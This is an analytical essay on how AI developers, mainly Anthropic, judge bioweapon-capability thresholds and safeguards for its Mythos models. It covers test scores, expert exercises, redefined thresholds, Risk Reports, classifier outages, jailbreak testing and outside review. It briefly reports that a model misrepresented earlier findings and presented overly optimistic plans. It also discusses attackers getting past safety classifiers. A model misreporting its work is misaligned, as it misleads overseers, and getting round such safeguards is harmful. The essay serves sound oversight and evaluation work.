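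The card describes this conclusion in three ways. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the findings, it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model has them. After the automated tests, it writes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. Only the first statement asserts that the model has the capabilities, so someone who reads just the summary could mistake a precautionary judgment for a measured result.

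### The Mythos 5.1 decision

The harder judgment in the card is whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the rare experts whose absence now limits the development of such weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, but holds this view "with some uncertainty".

The automated tests did little to support that conclusion. For each one, Anthropic names a score that it would consider notable, and the model reached nearly all of them:

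| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology design tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Passed on both |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | The score of a specialized protein model | Passed |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

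No decision followed automatically from these results. Anthropic describes the RNA and virus-shell tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the ability to design or predict new biological sequences. Passing them therefore removes one reason to rule out that the model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, but doesn't show that it has. To its credit, Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test, the only one in the table that made the model look weak, because it doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work.

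The remaining evidence was expert opinion. Specialists developed attack scenarios with a version of the model that rarely refuses, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a web search) to 4 (insights worthy of a world-leading expert). Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median was 2. No expert has yet given any model a 4, but three chemists are a small sample. Even if 63% of chemistry experts would have given the model a 4, there would be a 5% chance that none of these three did.

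The exercise closest to the wording of CB-2 was about protecting crops. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

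The exercise was too small to settle whether the model can substitute for specialists, though the result appears to favor that view. Two specialist teams and three generalist teams can finish in ten different orders, counting only which kind of team came where. Even if the specialists had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The exercise also can't show how generalists with AI compare with world-leading specialists without it, because every team had the model.

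Anthropic ruled out CB-2 mainly because of weaknesses its testers observed. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design. It presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them, sometimes misrepresented earlier findings, and made scaling errors as large as tenfold. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new agent with the model's help, reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible.

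These observations support the conclusion if a team would need a world-leading expert to make up for the weaknesses, but much less if an ordinary scientist could do so, since the threshold concerns a well-resourced team that can hire one. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, but the card doesn't establish how much expertise that takes.

| Inference | Supported by data | Resting on judgment |
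|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Automatic marks on unpublished RNA and virus-shell sequences | Expert ratings, which ran from 0 to 3 among three chemists |
| Generalization | Eight attempts by each model at the RNA and virus-shell tasks | That a small expert panel and one crop-disease scenario represent weapons research |
| Extrapolation | Almost nothing direct | That the observed weaknesses would stop a well-resourced team, and that attackers would get no more from the model than the testers did |
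| Decision | Tests of how well the safeguards resist attack | That the list of threats is complete and the remaining risk is low |

Two details further weaken the extrapolation. The experts used an early version of the model without its usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the released one, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. In the RNA task, the model improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it graded reports from earlier attempts and a larger budget, so the standard score was not the best it could do.

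### A change in the wording

The conclusion also depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By August, Anthropic had changed the test to whether a model could substitute for scarce experts. In its card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5.1 is slightly more capable, so both models would plausibly have crossed the February threshold.

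The change has a reasonable defence. Almost any good research assistant gives significant help, so the old wording might have covered models that add little to the danger. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biology safeguards than its weaker models, which is much of what the February policy promised for a model over the threshold. But "not crossed" no longer means what it meant in February, which matters when comparing the two verdicts.

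The August Risk Report gives three estimates for the novel-weapons threat, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that each threat actor attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then releases the result, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's high-end total of 1 in 50 per decade is ten times the upper figure, which would fit about ten actors.

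Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. He also asks whether the chance of success depends on how much help AI gives. That question matters most for a release decision, because an estimate of the total danger doesn't show how much of it the model adds.

### Did the November cards reason differently?

Anthropic reasoned in much the same way about Mythos 5.2, released in November, but with broader evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. If a working day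 is eight hours and the team is the same size, the speed-up is about 7.5 times, up from 4.2 with Opus 5.5.

Anthropic again pointed to poor judgment about which ideas were new or important, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed CB-2, but asked what score would have changed the decision. Without a cut-off stated in advance, a score of 3 could mean that the model is far from the threshold or only one generation away. He also doubted that this method would give warning before a model crosses the threshold.

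OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 has a similar gap in biology because the simulated laboratory test had no indicative threshold yet. In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from a precaution in August to a rule-in claim in November, so it had to base its case for release on safeguards.

Google DeepMind bases each of its thresholds on the smallest set of abilities that completes a path to severe harm. In principle, a developer could also argue that a path is blocked by showing that the model lacks one of those abilities, unless attackers can supply the missing ability themselves.

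### From fixed thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic released Opus 4 under a policy of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a threshold, the company would apply a specified level of protection, and it implied that it would pause development if it couldn't. In February 2026, it replaced the implied pause and most of the fixed levels with periodic Risk Reports.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. The first was that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The second was that it could not describe in much detail beforehand which tests and safeguards would be needed, so it recommended that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead. GovAI also describes how the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive measures.

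GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it would probably break, and they value the inclusion of models used only inside the company. But they think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk. A pause would also alarm the public in a way that a paragraph in a long report would not. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure.

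Mowshowitz was skeptical of risk reports too, but changed his mind when he saw how many embarrassing failures Anthropic chose to reveal in August. He still wants developers to honor a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the crossing shouldn't count. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obviously risky model even if it crosses none.

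Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the second kind. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld it from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. This was one of the company's most cautious decisions, and it did not depend on a separate cyber threshold because the company's scaling policy has none.

With an if-then rule, the developer fixes what Kane calls the decision inference before seeing the results. With a risk report, the developer can use evidence that the rule would have missed, but can also fit the argument to the answer it wants. For example, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

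### When the case rests on safeguards

Anthropic used to argue that its best models couldn't help with known biological weapons. It now argues that classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and protection of the model's weights keep dangerous users from getting that help. This replaces a rule-out claim about the model with one about attackers, namely that they can't reliably get past the safeguards. The new claim has the same weakness as the old one, because testers who find no jailbreaks (prompts or methods that get around the safeguards) may simply not have been good enough.

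Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. The strength of this evidence depends on who searched for jailbreaks. Mowshowitz concluded from the August Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what attackers could do.

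The argument also depends on how much help an attacker needs. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests at random. Someone who needs 20 answers would have to send about 400 requests, giving investigators about 380 blocked requests to notice. Someone who needs one answer would have to send only about 20. Real misses aren't random, though, because a trick that works once will often work again. Anthropic considers sustained help the greater danger. Mowshowitz accepts that but thinks a single exchange could matter a lot to a group with one specific problem left to solve.

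A classifier reduces risk only while it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the record-keeping that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside vendors that screened them could not have kept out a would-be attacker.

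Anthropic then had a Claude model search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the flagged conversations, but it is weak evidence about how many concerning conversations the search missed among the millions it didn't flag.

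The February Risk Report came out while this gap was still open, and Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Jailbreak tests could not have prevented the mistake, because they measured only how well the classifiers worked where they were running. A validity argument for safeguards therefore has to include evidence of coverage, such as results from harmless test requests that staff regularly send through every route to the model to check that the classifiers block them.

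### What outside reviewers found

Most outsiders have to judge these arguments from the published documents. In a 2025 review of the biology evaluations in system cards, Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch could clearly interpret only the results of these question sets, because example questions were usually available. For the other evaluations, developers had published too little detail to show what the measured performance meant.

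Question sets have since lost most of their value for ruling out dangerous capabilities, so decisions now depend on red-teaming and expert exercises, the kinds of evidence that Epoch found hardest to interpret.

In August 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting what a test measures, how developers ran it and how the result affected their decision. It includes a three-page template and initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks. A standard like this lets outsiders see whether a test was well designed, but a developer could complete the template and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

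A reviewer with access to private material can check much more. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR published its original review on May 8, too late to affect the release it was about, though a late review can still improve the next argument. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than the ones under review, a month earlier.

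Anthropic also had a copy of its own model, Mythos 5, review the draft of the August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft was misleading. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. It described the draft as candid overall, but criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and also criticized the complete removal of an important incident. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said that some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. Publishing them was unusually open, but this is still a weak substitute for outside review, because the company built the reviewer and controlled what it could see.

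GovAI reports that Anthropic responds to calls for wider outside review by saying that no well-established organizations exist to do the work. GovAI argues that a promise to hire such organizations would help create them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can already request an external review of a Risk Report but did not request one for the August report.

Lawmakers have faced the same lack of detail. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs, the Office of Rep. Casar sent a follow-up letter asking which models, dates and kinds of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there had been no other incidents. The incident rate, about 1 in 47,000 runs, means little if most runs gave the model no opportunity to attack anything.

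### Decision rules fixed before testing

Developers would help most by stating, before testing, which results would lead to which decision. Anthropic has come close to this for automated research. In one of its internal tests, a model tries to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks a model scoring about 85% could replace its research staff, and that its best internal model scored 62.8%. People can dispute the 85% threshold, but they can see how far below it the model scored.

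A rule for novel weapons could use the crop exercise. Since the danger is severe, the burden of proof would fall on the developer, which would treat a model as having crossed CB-2 unless specialist teams clearly outscored generalist teams when both had the model. Suppose the true gap is one standard deviation, which would put the average specialist team ahead of about 84% of generalist teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a one-sided 5% test, the developer would need roughly this many teams of each kind:

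*n* ≈ 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 1² ≈ 12.4, or 13 after rounding up

The exercise for Mythos 5.1 had two specialist teams and three generalist teams, so under this rule the teams' ranking alone would not have been enough to clear the model. The rule would also need several scenarios, chosen by people outside the company, because a single crop disease might happen to require little specialist knowledge.

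A fixed rule will sometimes lead to a foolish decision, as Anthropic fears. The developer could keep the right to override the rule if it publishes the original rule, the result and its reasons for departing from them. If it rewords a threshold, it could report its conclusion under both the old and the new wording for at least one release, so that readers can tell whether the model has changed or only the definition.

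Full reporting would cover every test the developer planned, including the ones it dropped. Anthropic did not run its older automated research tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores. That's a sensible reason to stop, but it makes the risk assessment rely more on the judgment of Anthropic's own staff. For expert ratings, developers could publish the number of experts, each score and the reasons for any large disagreement, such as the one between a chemist who gave a 0 and two colleagues who found the model as useful as a specialist.

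Outside reviewers should receive the decision rule when the developer writes it and the results as they come in, so that the reviewers can finish before release. They would also need the unredacted evidence and the right to publish their verdict even if the company disagrees. The Mythos 5.1 card includes outside grading of individual biology exercises, but no outside judgment on whether the model crosses CB-2. Since that conclusion rests mostly on expert opinion, one of the easiest ways to test it would be to ask a second panel that hadn't seen Anthropic's answer.
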